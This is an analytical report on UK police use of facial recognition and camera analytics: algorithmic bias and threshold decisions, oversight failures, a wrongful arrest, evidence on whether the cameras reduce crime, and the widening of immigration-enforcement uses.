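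Bad footage can cause misses or wrong candidates, depending on how the search is run. With a fixed threshold, blur mostly lowers the scores and causes misses. If the investigator asks for the best candidates regardless of score, the software always returns some, and a poor probe image makes it more likely that they're all wrong.

### Behaviour detection

The evidence is much weaker for behaviour detection than for facial recognition. There appears to be no published test, comparable to NPL's, that measures the AI cameras sold to councils against a known number of real events and a known amount of ordinary footage.

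The studies described earlier give only partial answers. Cavasin and colleagues' most selective model almost never flagged ordinary footage, but 50 recordings are too few to show whether a street camera would raise a false alarm once a day or once a year. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model named the right kind of event, but an operator also needs to know how often the software reports an event when nothing is happening.

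Fights are rare, so even a few false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Suppose one fight a month happens in view of a camera, and the software detects every fight but also raises one false alarm a day. Only about one alarm in 31 would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Behaviour detection is also harder to test than face recognition. A face match is either right or wrong, but two observers may disagree about whether teenagers pushing each other at a bus stop are being aggressive. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little without the definition of the behaviour, the number of real incidents in the test and the number of false alarms per camera per day.

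## What happens when an error is found?

In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs learned that the software behind the Police National Database was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The chiefs made the software stricter, then went back to the old setting the next month. The public found out about the bias in December 2025. Essex Police found a different bias in its live system and stopped using the system for months.

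### The Police National Database

After the database's search software was upgraded in 2021, searches rose from nearly 20,000 that year to 85,000 in 2022, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). The Home Office had already tested the new version in 2022 and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal police documents that the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and uneven results between racial groups. The following winter the Home Office commissioned fuller tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), while also working to increase the number of searches.

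The policing minister later gave Parliament the official dates. According to Jones (2026), in *Police*, NPL shared its draft findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October 2025.

When police chiefs learned of the findings, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed its order the following month.

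At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 more searches a month would return no candidates for an officer to review. The harm depends on how many of the missing candidates were the right person, which nobody appears to have counted. In NPL's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the software's correct matches. If the NPCC made a similar change, and if police searched with photographs as good as NPL's, most of the lost results were wrong. But blurred CCTV stills lower the scores of correct matches, so some of the lost leads were probably real. Police could have estimated the proportion by rerunning searches from solved cases at both settings.

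The forces reasonably argued that a missed match may leave a violent offender free, while a wrong candidate wastes only a few minutes if a trained reviewer rejects it. Pete Fussey, who studied the Metropolitan Police's early trials, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology was useful only if police accepted its biases. As a compromise, the NPCC could have kept the higher threshold for theft and allowed the lower one for murder or rape, with a second specialist checking the results.

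The police were responsible for the decision. In a second parliamentary answer, in March 2026, Jones said the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the NPCC's behalf. That officer has to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. Forces that want more leads can complain to the officer, who is a colleague, but most people who are wrongly matched don't know they have anything to complain about.

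The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using by late 2025. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, which suggests that the threshold is not strict. These figures come from an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, as summarised in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. The inspectors may have counted differently from the NPCC, so the rise from 56% may not be real.

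### Who knew about the bias, and when

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) first heard of the bias in late November 2025. The Home Office had received the draft findings about 20 months earlier, and police chiefs had known for about 14 months. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

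Police and crime commissioners, who hold local forces in England and Wales to account, were angrier. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that the failures had been known for some time, yet nobody had told the communities affected or leading figures in the sector, and that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework."

Some of the delay is defensible because the first results were drafts, and the Home Office says it examined them with NPL and discussed the risks with policing experts. But the NPCC considered them reliable enough to change a national setting in autumn 2024, and the final report was ready seven months before the regulator heard of it. During that time, a defence lawyer had no reason to ask what threshold the system had used when it returned a client's name.

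The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm never decides anything. A trained operator looks at the candidates and passes on any that seem to match. An investigating officer then checks the image again and has to look for other evidence before acting. The department says these safeguards were in place before the tests, and that police have since reissued their guidance and updated equality assessments. It also asked HMICFRS to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

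The longer-term fix is the IDEMIA algorithm that NPL tested, which is part of a £26 million national system. The Home Office had expected it to be working in 2026. In March, Jones said that police would test it "in the coming months" and that an evaluation would inform rollout decisions. By early December, there appears to have been no announcement that it had replaced the old software. Police will also have to choose a threshold for the new system, and could again choose one at which results differ between the groups.

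### Essex stops its cameras

In May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained Essex Police's equality impact assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticised the force for relying entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms. The force had promised to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Biometric Update reports that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software. Essex used Corsight's software, which scores faces on a different scale.

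The force had meanwhile commissioned the NPL and Cambridge tests of its own system. The Cambridge team, which found the higher identification rate for Black people, worked between January and June 2025. Essex stopped using the system after 26 August. It then reviewed the results with its supplier, sought a software update, asked for a further academic assessment and revised its policies. In March 2026 it said it was confident enough to start again, and it has since done so. In the statement quoted by Wilding and Booth, the force does not say what the update changed.

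Computer Weekly asked whether the study or the earlier criticism had prompted the pause. The force said it had acted because one of the two studies indicated potential bias.

| | Police National Database | Essex's live system |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bias | NPL, in tests for the Home Office | Cambridge researchers, in tests for the force |
| Who could stop or restrict the system | The NPCC, or the ICO by a binding order | Essex Police, or the ICO by a binding order |
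| What the police did | Raised the threshold, then lowered it the next month | Stopped deployments for more than six months |
| When the regulator knew | About 20 months after the first findings | By its audit in November 2025, about three months after the last deployment |
| When the public knew | December 2025 | March 2026 |

Essex behaved better, but it also had less to lose by stopping. It used camera vans only occasionally, while every force in the country uses the national database for all kinds of investigations. Essex had also already faced public criticism, whereas the only complaints the NPCC is known to have received in autumn 2024 came from its own users, who wanted more matches.

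In each case, outside researchers found the problem because a public body had paid them to look for it. Neither routine police monitoring nor a complaint from somebody wrongly matched had revealed it. Without those tests, both systems would probably have kept running at the same settings.

### What the regulator's audits added

The ICO did not discover the bias in Essex either. The force had already paused its use of the cameras when the auditors arrived in November 2025. The auditors recorded that the force was monitoring the risks through a working group and a strategic board, and said the force had to reduce those risks before using the cameras again. The audit was most useful for making the pause public.

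The auditors gave Essex a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a "high" one for retrospective searches. Essex, like other forces, searches the Police National Database, and it received the high rating in the same month that the regulator learned of the bias in the national software. The ratings cover compliance with data protection law, so they are compatible with the finding of bias. But a councillor who read "high assurance" could easily think that someone had checked whether the software worked equally well for everyone.

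The ICO's earlier audit of South Wales and Gwent police had similar limits. It covered staff training, the retention of personal information and impact assessments, and did not focus on the technology itself, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO had agreed the scope with the two forces. Agreeing the scope is normal, but it makes auditors less likely to find a problem nobody has told them about.

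Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The audits found weaknesses in senior oversight, training, accuracy checks, and records of where images came from and who received them. Some forces also needed to make sure they weren't keeping images for too long. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition.

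Retrospective errors are worrying because they can be harder to correct on the spot than live ones. After a live alert, a nearby officer can compare the person with the photograph within minutes, whereas a retrospective match may send officers from a different force to someone's home weeks after the crime.

In the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Keaney said all forces should routinely test for bias, including in who is on their watchlists. A force can examine its own watchlists fairly cheaply. Testing the algorithm takes hundreds of volunteers, so it makes more sense for a national body to test each version once and send the results to every force and the ICO at the same time.

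### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He says he had never been to Milton Keynes, and he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at about 2am.

Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with a CCTV image of the burglar, and the software returned Choudhury's photograph. The force then asked Hampshire officers to arrest him. In Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury lists what he noticed when he saw the picture:

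- The suspect looked about 18, some ten years younger than him.
- The suspect had no facial hair, while Choudhury wears a beard.
- The suspect's skin was lighter and his nose was bigger.
- Their eyes and lips were different shapes.

Choudhury himself described the two men as having similar curly hair. The officers who chose him were comparing the CCTV image with a 2021 photograph of him, which may not have shown the beard or the full age difference.

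Officers had reason for doubt even without comparing faces. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his solicitor, Iain Gould, points out that Choudhury lived 100 miles from the crime and had no convictions, and that the photograph of him was more than four years old. These facts didn't rule him out, since burglars travel and many have never been caught, but they were a good reason to find out where he had been on the day of the crime before sending anyone to arrest him.

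Police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him before. In 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth, they arrested him after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture. The High Court had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. Yet in 2021 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner, found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, whether or not the person was convicted. In 2023 he estimated that the database held "probably several million" unlawful images, according to Computer Weekly. Officers photographed Choudhury again in January 2026, and he fears that the new picture will lead to more arrests.

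Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But it told journalists that the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that he matched the man in the footage, and that racial profiling had not influenced it. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful.

Both explanations could be true, but the second is a weak defence. The software had searched about 19 million photographs for faces like the burglar's, so even its wrong candidates will tend to look like him. An officer who then sees a resemblance has mostly repeated the software's test. A phone record or a work calendar would have been a separate check. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him they had compared the footage with his picture and already knew he wasn't the suspect.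 If so, a careful look was enough to clear him, but it came hours after the arrest.

He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection law, the Equality Act and his right to private life, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. A ruling could establish how much checking police must do before arresting someone because of a match.

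In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom they had wrongly arrested over stalking offences and held for 13 hours. Wilding reports that he was 32nd on the list of suggested matches. If the list ran from the highest score down, the software had rated 31 other people as more like the suspect, and the person reviewing the list also made an error.

### How well do people match faces?

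Most people recognise their friends even in poor pictures, but psychologists have repeatedly found that they are not nearly as good with strangers as they assume. In 1999 Vicki Bruce and colleagues showed volunteers a good-quality video still of a young man beside ten photographs taken on the same day. The volunteers picked him about 70% of the time when he was among the ten, and picked someone about 30% of the time when he wasn't.

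Years of experience don't seem to make people much better at matching faces to photographs. In 2014 David White and colleagues tested whether Australian passport officers could tell if a photograph showed the person in front of them. The officers accepted about 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and the most experienced did no better than the newest.

In 2015, White's group tested a task closer to the one police do. They showed people lists of candidates that facial recognition software had picked from a large passport database, and asked them to find the right face or say that it wasn't there. Students were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport staff who used the system every day did about as well as the students, but specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate. The task is hard because the software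 has already removed everyone who looks obviously different.

"Trained operator" could therefore mean someone who performs like the examiners or like the students. The Home Office says that all users of the Police National Database receive College of Policing training, but it doesn't appear to have published how often they pick the wrong face. NPL's tests measured only the software. Someone could test the operators similarly, using candidate lists for which the right answer is already known.

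Other experiments tested people who already knew the computer's answer. In 2018 Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled on screen as the same person or different people. Most of the labels were correct, but the volunteers made more mistakes when a label was wrong.

John Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that a label shifted people's ratings of how similar two faces were by about one step on the scale, whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human. The volunteers were still just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. This bias is harder to correct than carelessness, because telling people to look more closely may not change how much resemblance they require.

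The participants were volunteers whose mistakes could not get anyone detained. Police officers may take more care, although pressure to solve a case could make them less careful. The experiments still expose a weakness in the two-stage review that the Home Office relies on. The investigating officer receives an image that the software has suggested and an operator has confirmed, which is much like receiving a pair already labelled "same". Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept 30% of bad matches. Only 9% would get past both if they judged independently, compared with 30% if the second simply followed the first.

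People can still improve on the software. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that combining the separate judgements of one facial examiner and the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. Police could keep the judgements separate by giving the second reviewer several similar faces without scores or rankings, and without saying which one the operator chose. This would add a few minutes to each search, which is little compared with ten hours in a cell.

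### The people nobody counts

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to the NPCC documents. The next month, five weeks before police arrested Choudhury, the police and crime commissioners said that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, and that this was "more by luck than design".

A count of zero is reliable only if police forces report the errors they find. An officer at Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that facial recognition was already under strategic review, so there was no need to raise his arrest as part of "wider organisational learning". If every force did the same, the national reviewers would have no cases to review, though the decision may have seemed sensible to somebody handling one complaint.

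People whom police question and quickly rule out are even less likely to be counted, because there is no arrest to record and often no complaint. Choudhury learned about the face match only after he complained. Two other solicitors told Wilding they were working on claims of wrongful arrest, but a person who doesn't know software was involved has little reason to call a lawyer about it. If one search in 1,000 led officers to question the wrong person, that would be about 290 people a year. The true number could be much higher or lower.

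Police don't always have the basic records needed to investigate an error. According to CaraComp, HMICFRS found in November 2026 that officers were not always logging their use of facial recognition, and sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Some forces have not even known they were using it. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that 13 of the UK's 45 territorial forces denied using retrospective facial recognition in 2022, although Home Office figures showed they had run thousands of searches.

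Scotland has shown that reviewers can count the results of searches as well as the searches themselves. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* covers 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, of which 3,813 used the Police National Database. The searches produced 81 leads, or about one in 50. By comparison, 56% or 74% of searches across the UK returned a possible match. The figures cover different years and forces, but they suggest that most possible matches don't help to solve a crime. An audit still has to find out what happened to the people pictured in those matches.

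To do that, it would need these records:

| Record | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Each search: who ran it, why, the probe image, the threshold and the software version | Whether the search was justified, and which errors to expect |
| The full list of candidates, with scores and ranks | Whether the reviewer chose a weak match, as in the South Wales case |
| Each reviewer's decision and reasons, and whether they had seen the score or a colleague's opinion | Whether the second check was a separate one |
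| The age of the database photograph and the legal basis for keeping it | Whether police should have been able to search it at all |
| Other evidence gathered before officers approached anyone | Whether police treated the match as a lead or as proof |
| What officers did, including visits, questioning, searches and hours in custody | How much harm fell short of a recorded wrongful arrest |
| The outcome, and why police ruled the person out | How often the match was wrong |
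| The age, sex and ethnicity of everyone approached | Whether the bias found in the laboratory also affects who police question |
| Each change of threshold, with the reasons and the effect on correct and wrong matches | Whether a reversal like that of 2024 was justified |

Even complete records would omit the guilty people the software failed to find, so auditors would also have to rerun searches from solved cases.

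Keeping these records takes officers' time and creates a new file on people who have done nothing wrong, held by the organisation that wrongly suspected them. An outside body could hold the records instead and delete the names once it had checked the cases. After ruling someone out, police could also tell them that a face match had led officers to them. Secrecy may be necessary while somebody is still a suspect, but usually not once police know they have the wrong person.

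## Do the added analytics reduce crime?

Facial recognition can lead to mistakes like Alvi Choudhury's arrest, and it scans thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Whether these harms are acceptable depends on what the public gets in return. Essex Police's impact assessment treats a deployment as proportionate if the disadvantages to individuals do not outweigh the advantages. An officer can't apply that test without estimating the advantages. The High Court didn't provide an estimate in Shaun Thompson's case because the claimants did not argue proportionality.

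Police usually point to the number of arrests. That number relates mainly to the first of three possible benefits, and each benefit needs a different comparison:

| Benefit | What police usually report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| People located: police find someone they are already looking for | Alerts and arrests | How many of the same people officers would have found anyway |
| Crimes solved: police put a name to an unknown offender | Individual cases | The share of similar crimes that police solve without the software |
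| Crimes prevented | The change in recorded crime since the year before | Crime over the same period in similar places without the software |

An arrest can enforce the law without preventing a crime. For example, a man who skipped a court date years ago may have stopped offending since.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and one false alert led to a brief conversation with officers. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was 21% lower. The Home Office repeated these figures in November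 2026 when it announced plans for a new law.

The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they prevent crime. The cameras ran only while officers were present. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, which is a little over 2% of the six months. The cameras could explain the whole fall only if they also reduced crime during the other 98% of the time.

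The cameras may have caused the fall in crime. Some of the people arrested may have been prolific offenders, and others may have stayed away because they couldn't tell when the cameras were on. The Spectator Australia attributes the fall to deterrence, citing evidence that people offend less when they are likely to be caught. But a live system raises the risk of being caught only for people on the watchlist, so a thief the police aren't yet looking for can walk past without triggering an alert.

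The Met's announcement gives no comparison area. If crime also fell by 8% in similar town centres without cameras, the pilot could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the drop. Each operation also brought specialist officers and neighbourhood teams to the high street, and their presence may have prevented crime with or without the software. According to Lawyer Monthly, the Met acknowledged that the season and wider policing can affect crime trends. Comparing the same months of the year accounts for the season but not for wider policing.

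The choice of site also affects the results. The Met picked Croydon because it was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had gone well. If police choose a place when its crime is unusually high, crime will often fall afterwards whatever they do.

The 10.5% could understate the effect of live facial recognition, because the technology may already have been in use during the comparison period. Croydon had van-based deployments that led to 133 arrests in 2024, according to a student article published by the University of Glasgow. If some of those deployments took place in the last three months of that year, the pilot was partly a comparison between more facial recognition and less.

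Crime may also have moved elsewhere. Wilding found that it rose in one of the areas immediately around the cameras and in three of the six wards next to Fairfield, where the cameras are. He says these rises do not disprove an effect. They are weak evidence of displacement, because crime would be expected to rise in some wards and fall in others even if the cameras had no effect. A better test would compare total crime in Fairfield and its neighbouring wards with the total for a similar group of wards elsewhere.

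The 21% figure needs particular caution. The Met describes it as the biggest reduction, and the largest change among several categories is often partly luck. Much violence against women also happens at home, where street cameras can't record it. Arresting a wanted abuser could still prevent some of it, but the Met would need to show that this happened.

### Would police have found these people anyway?

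One of the people arrested in Croydon was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years over a 2004 assault case, and ordinary policing had failed to find her. Another was a man wanted for a rape reported to have taken place in Croydon that November. Detectives were presumably already looking for him, so the camera may have brought his arrest forward by days or months.

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, has said that the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without it, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. She told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods takes 53.9% more officer hours. At that rate, the hours spent in Croydon would have produced about 112 arrests by traditional methods instead of 173, so the technology added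 about 61.

That is a useful gain, though much smaller than the headline number. It is also uncertain, because the Met told Wilding that the calculation didn't account for the cost of the technology or the types of offence, and sixty extra arrests for shoplifting are worth less than sixty for rape. Wilding also asked six other forces, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council whether they had assessed cost-effectiveness, and none had. Meanwhile, the government has put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans.

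Arrests per face scanned differ greatly between deployments:

| Deployment | Faces scanned or people passing | Arrests | Faces or people per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romford, one day in February 2019 | 10,100 | 3 | 3,400 |
| Croydon, vans in 2024 | 128,518 | 133 | 970 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras in 2025–26 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Essex, 16 deployments after the 2026 restart | 281,000 | 44 | 6,400 |
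| British Transport Police trial in London | Over 500,000 | 0 | No arrests |

The Romford figures come from *Face Recognition* (2024), which proposes a framework for judging whether a use is proportionate. The Essex totals are sums of the results Essex Police publishes for each deployment. Carter (2026) reports the last result in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*.

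The difference between Croydon and the railway trial suggests that the choice of place and watchlist matters at least as much as the software. In Croydon, the fixed cameras scanned almost three times as many passers-by per arrest as the vans had. Perhaps police had already arrested the easiest people to find, or wanted people had learned to avoid the high street. The Met may also have run the cameras at less productive times. If arrests per scan keep falling, a permanent camera will scan more and more innocent people for each arrest, and last year's results will overstate its benefit.

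### The Essex study

The University of Cambridge team that tested the accuracy of Essex's system also studied whether deployments affected crime. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey reported the work in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (March 2026). According to a summary by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, they found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments. The research itself was independent, and the police had commissioned it.

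A small effect would be easy to miss. Suppose a town centre has ten recorded crimes on a normal day. That number would vary by about three in either direction by chance, while a 10% fall would be only one crime. Even if researchers knew the normal level exactly, they would need about 80 one-day deployments for a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall. Essex had made 77 deployments by the time it paused them in August 2025, according to Biometric Update, and the research had ended that June.

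The Essex result is therefore evidence against a large deterrent effect from occasional van visits. It is weaker evidence about Croydon, where the cameras returned to the same two spots for six months. It is still better evidence than the Croydon figure on whether facial recognition prevents crime, because the Essex researchers set out to measure that effect.

### Studies of American cities

The most favourable research is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police in these cities adopted facial recognition at different times, so the study broadly compares the change in crime after a city adopted it with the change over the same years in other cities. It found lower rates of homicide and serious violence after adoption, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violent offences.

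This design is much better than comparing one town with its own previous year. But police departments chose when to adopt the software, and a department that buys new software may also be hiring detectives or changing its patrols. The study also found larger reductions in cities that adopted early, when the software was far worse. Those cities had longer to learn to use it, but they may also have had better-run police departments. Statisticians have shown that the standard version of this method can give misleading results when effects differ between early and late adopters, because it uses some early adopters as the comparison for later ones.

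Other American results are less encouraging. Gao, in a student thesis comparing Chicago with Milwaukee, found no link between facial recognition and homicide, robbery, assault or theft. With only two cities, any local change in Milwaukee could hide or mimic an effect. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. They matched cities on recorded characteristics, but the cities could still have differed in other ways. Their result covers arrests more generally, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on violent offences.

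American police have mostly used facial recognition to search databases after a crime. Even if the 268-city result is right, it supports such searches much more than it supports live facial recognition on a high street.

### What analytics add to ordinary cameras

Researchers know more about cameras without analytics. Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with CCTV, relative to comparison areas. CCTV had its largest effect in car parks and no clear effect on violent crime. Crime fell more under schemes in which staff actively watched the screens than under those that only recorded. The public often doesn't know where the cameras are, which hinders such research, as *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) points out.

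If active watching helps, software that watches continuously should help too, but an earlier experiment by Piza's group in Newark, New Jersey, suggests that the benefit may depend on having someone to respond. The researchers randomly assigned 38 camera areas to normal monitoring or to an extra operator with two patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell in the areas with the extra operator and cars, compared with the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the watching from that of the response, but a council that buys the software without having anyone to send is buying only part of the combination that worked in Newark.

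Better detection can also make crime appear to rise. *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (2018) predicts that automated cameras will catch events that people miss and lead to more arrests. If a camera reports fights that nobody used to report, recorded violence will increase even if the street is no more dangerous. Researchers evaluating behaviour detection should therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on the cameras, such as hospital admissions for assault.

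Footage also helps police to solve crimes. Matthew Ashby (2017) studied about 251,000 crimes on Britain's railways and found that investigators had footage in 45% of cases and considered it useful in 29%. Retrospective facial recognition could make footage useful in more cases by identifying people whom nobody recognises. At Scotland's rate of about one lead per 50 searches, UK police would have got nearly 6,000 leads in the year to March 2026. Police might have solved some of those cases without the software, and some of the leads will have been wrong.

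### The police case and the reply

The police's case is strongest for crimes by strangers. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes a woman who reported that a man had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him within 48 hours, and he is now in prison for life. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a match identified him. No officer could have compared those images with millions of photographs by hand, so it is more plausible that police needed the software in these cases than to find a wanted man on his local high street.

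The Home Office also credits live recognition with 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025, for offences including rape, domestic abuse and robbery. Police in Croydon used it to catch a man who was breaching the conditions of his electronic tag, which related to an alleged strangulation and assaults on emergency workers. He was later jailed for 18 months. Enforcing such conditions protects victims even if overall crime doesn't change, so the police may still have a case for using live recognition without proof that it deters crime.

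There is less evidence that the technology helps find missing people. Essex Police lists finding missing or vulnerable people among its purposes, but the deployment results on the force's website give no separate figure for them. Hong Kong's police found a missing care-home resident during a trial. In London, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met doesn't use live facial recognition to find missing people. The Home Office guide's example is a 15-year-old whom officers stopped and then identified with a phone app, without using a street camera.

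Some police claims go well beyond the evidence. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, partly credited facial recognition for London's low murder rate. He said a two-hour operation might produce 15 arrests. In Croydon, the average was between three and four arrests per two hours, and nobody has shown how many murders those arrests prevented.

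Critics answer that the serious cases are not typical. Both Garbett and Wilding found that theft was the main reason for arrests, and theft is a weaker reason than serious crime for checking everyone's face. Wilding also points out that police will find more suspects the more widely they use the cameras. This is the best reply to the argument that arrest numbers justify the cameras, because the same argument would justify a camera on every street. To decide when to stop adding cameras, police need to know how much each additional one achieves and how many more people it scans.

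The Met could test whether the cameras reduce crime by randomly assigning ten of 30 similar hotspots to cameras with officers, ten to the same officers without cameras, and ten to normal policing, then counting crime in each hotspot and the streets around it. To measure the effect on arrests, it could compare how quickly police find people on its watchlists with how quickly they find similar wanted people who are not on them. The experiment would be much easier to run before the cameras become permanent.

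## How do uses widen after installation?

An estimate of what facial recognition achieves applies only to the use studied, and police often find other uses once a system is running. Researchers usually call this widening of uses function creep, also known as scope creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) first analysed it in depth. The paper defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to challenge.

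"Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does, not just the amount. Adding ten cameras to look for the same wanted people only enlarges the system, but using the existing cameras to check on people who aren't wanted is transformative, even though the equipment is the same. A change is imperceptible if it comes in steps so small that nobody stops to decide whether to make it.

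Planned expansion differs from function creep. According to the abstract of Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep*, posted by The Living Library, function creep worries people partly because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative" and so escapes the debate it needs. If a council announces a new use, explains how it differs from the old one and votes on it, the expansion isn't function creep in Koops's sense, even if residents hate the result.

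Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this view treats repurposing as an exception, when facial recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed". That description is fair, since the same software will search for any set of faces. Officials who approve it should therefore expect other uses and decide in advance who will judge them. Koops's definition is still useful for judging them, because its test is whether anyone has admitted that a use is new and defended it.

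Camera analytics have spread by at least five routes, and one programme can take several of them.

### New purposes: immigration enforcement in Britain

Immigration Enforcement is the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in the UK. In November 2025 it began testing live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead, to catch people trying to return after the UK had deported them, as PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) explained. Within about a year the purpose had changed three times:

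- In November 2025 the watchlist could hold only people subject to a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* called the project a "time-limited" proof of concept at a port.
- In February 2026 the department added people wanted for immigration-related crimes. The opening of the new version, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, speaks of deployments at a "port or ports" and drops the time limit.
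- In October 2026 a further version added administrative cases, in which the person may have broken immigration rules without committing a crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) dates it to 8 October.
- On 25 and 26 November 2026 immigration officers and Greater Manchester Police used two camera vans in Piccadilly Gardens, in the middle of Manchester.

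The two trials at the port in November 2025 scanned 7,512 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*.

The Home Office approved every step itself, without a vote in Parliament. It wrote the policies, and an authorising officer signs off each deployment under its own procedures. Harkness (2026), in *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, notes that news of plans for a large expansion came out on 4 November, the day the department promised a law with stronger safeguards. The department was considering places that included transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

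The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026) argues that because the port already has CCTV, people there expect less privacy and the extra intrusion is "relatively low". But the old cameras only recorded people and didn't compare their faces with a list. Nearly every British town centre has CCTV, so the same argument would make facial recognition easier to justify in almost any town. The document also let officials use a confirmed match for a "general immigration purpose" in exceptional cases, eight months before the policy openly covered administrative cases.

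Out-of-date signs in Manchester told shoppers that officers were looking for people "attempting to enter the UK" in breach of a deportation order, according to Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026). The group campaigns for migrants and went there to intervene in stops, so its account of how officers behaved is one-sided, but the signs' wording is easy to check. Its observers saw several police arrests and no immigration arrests on the first day.

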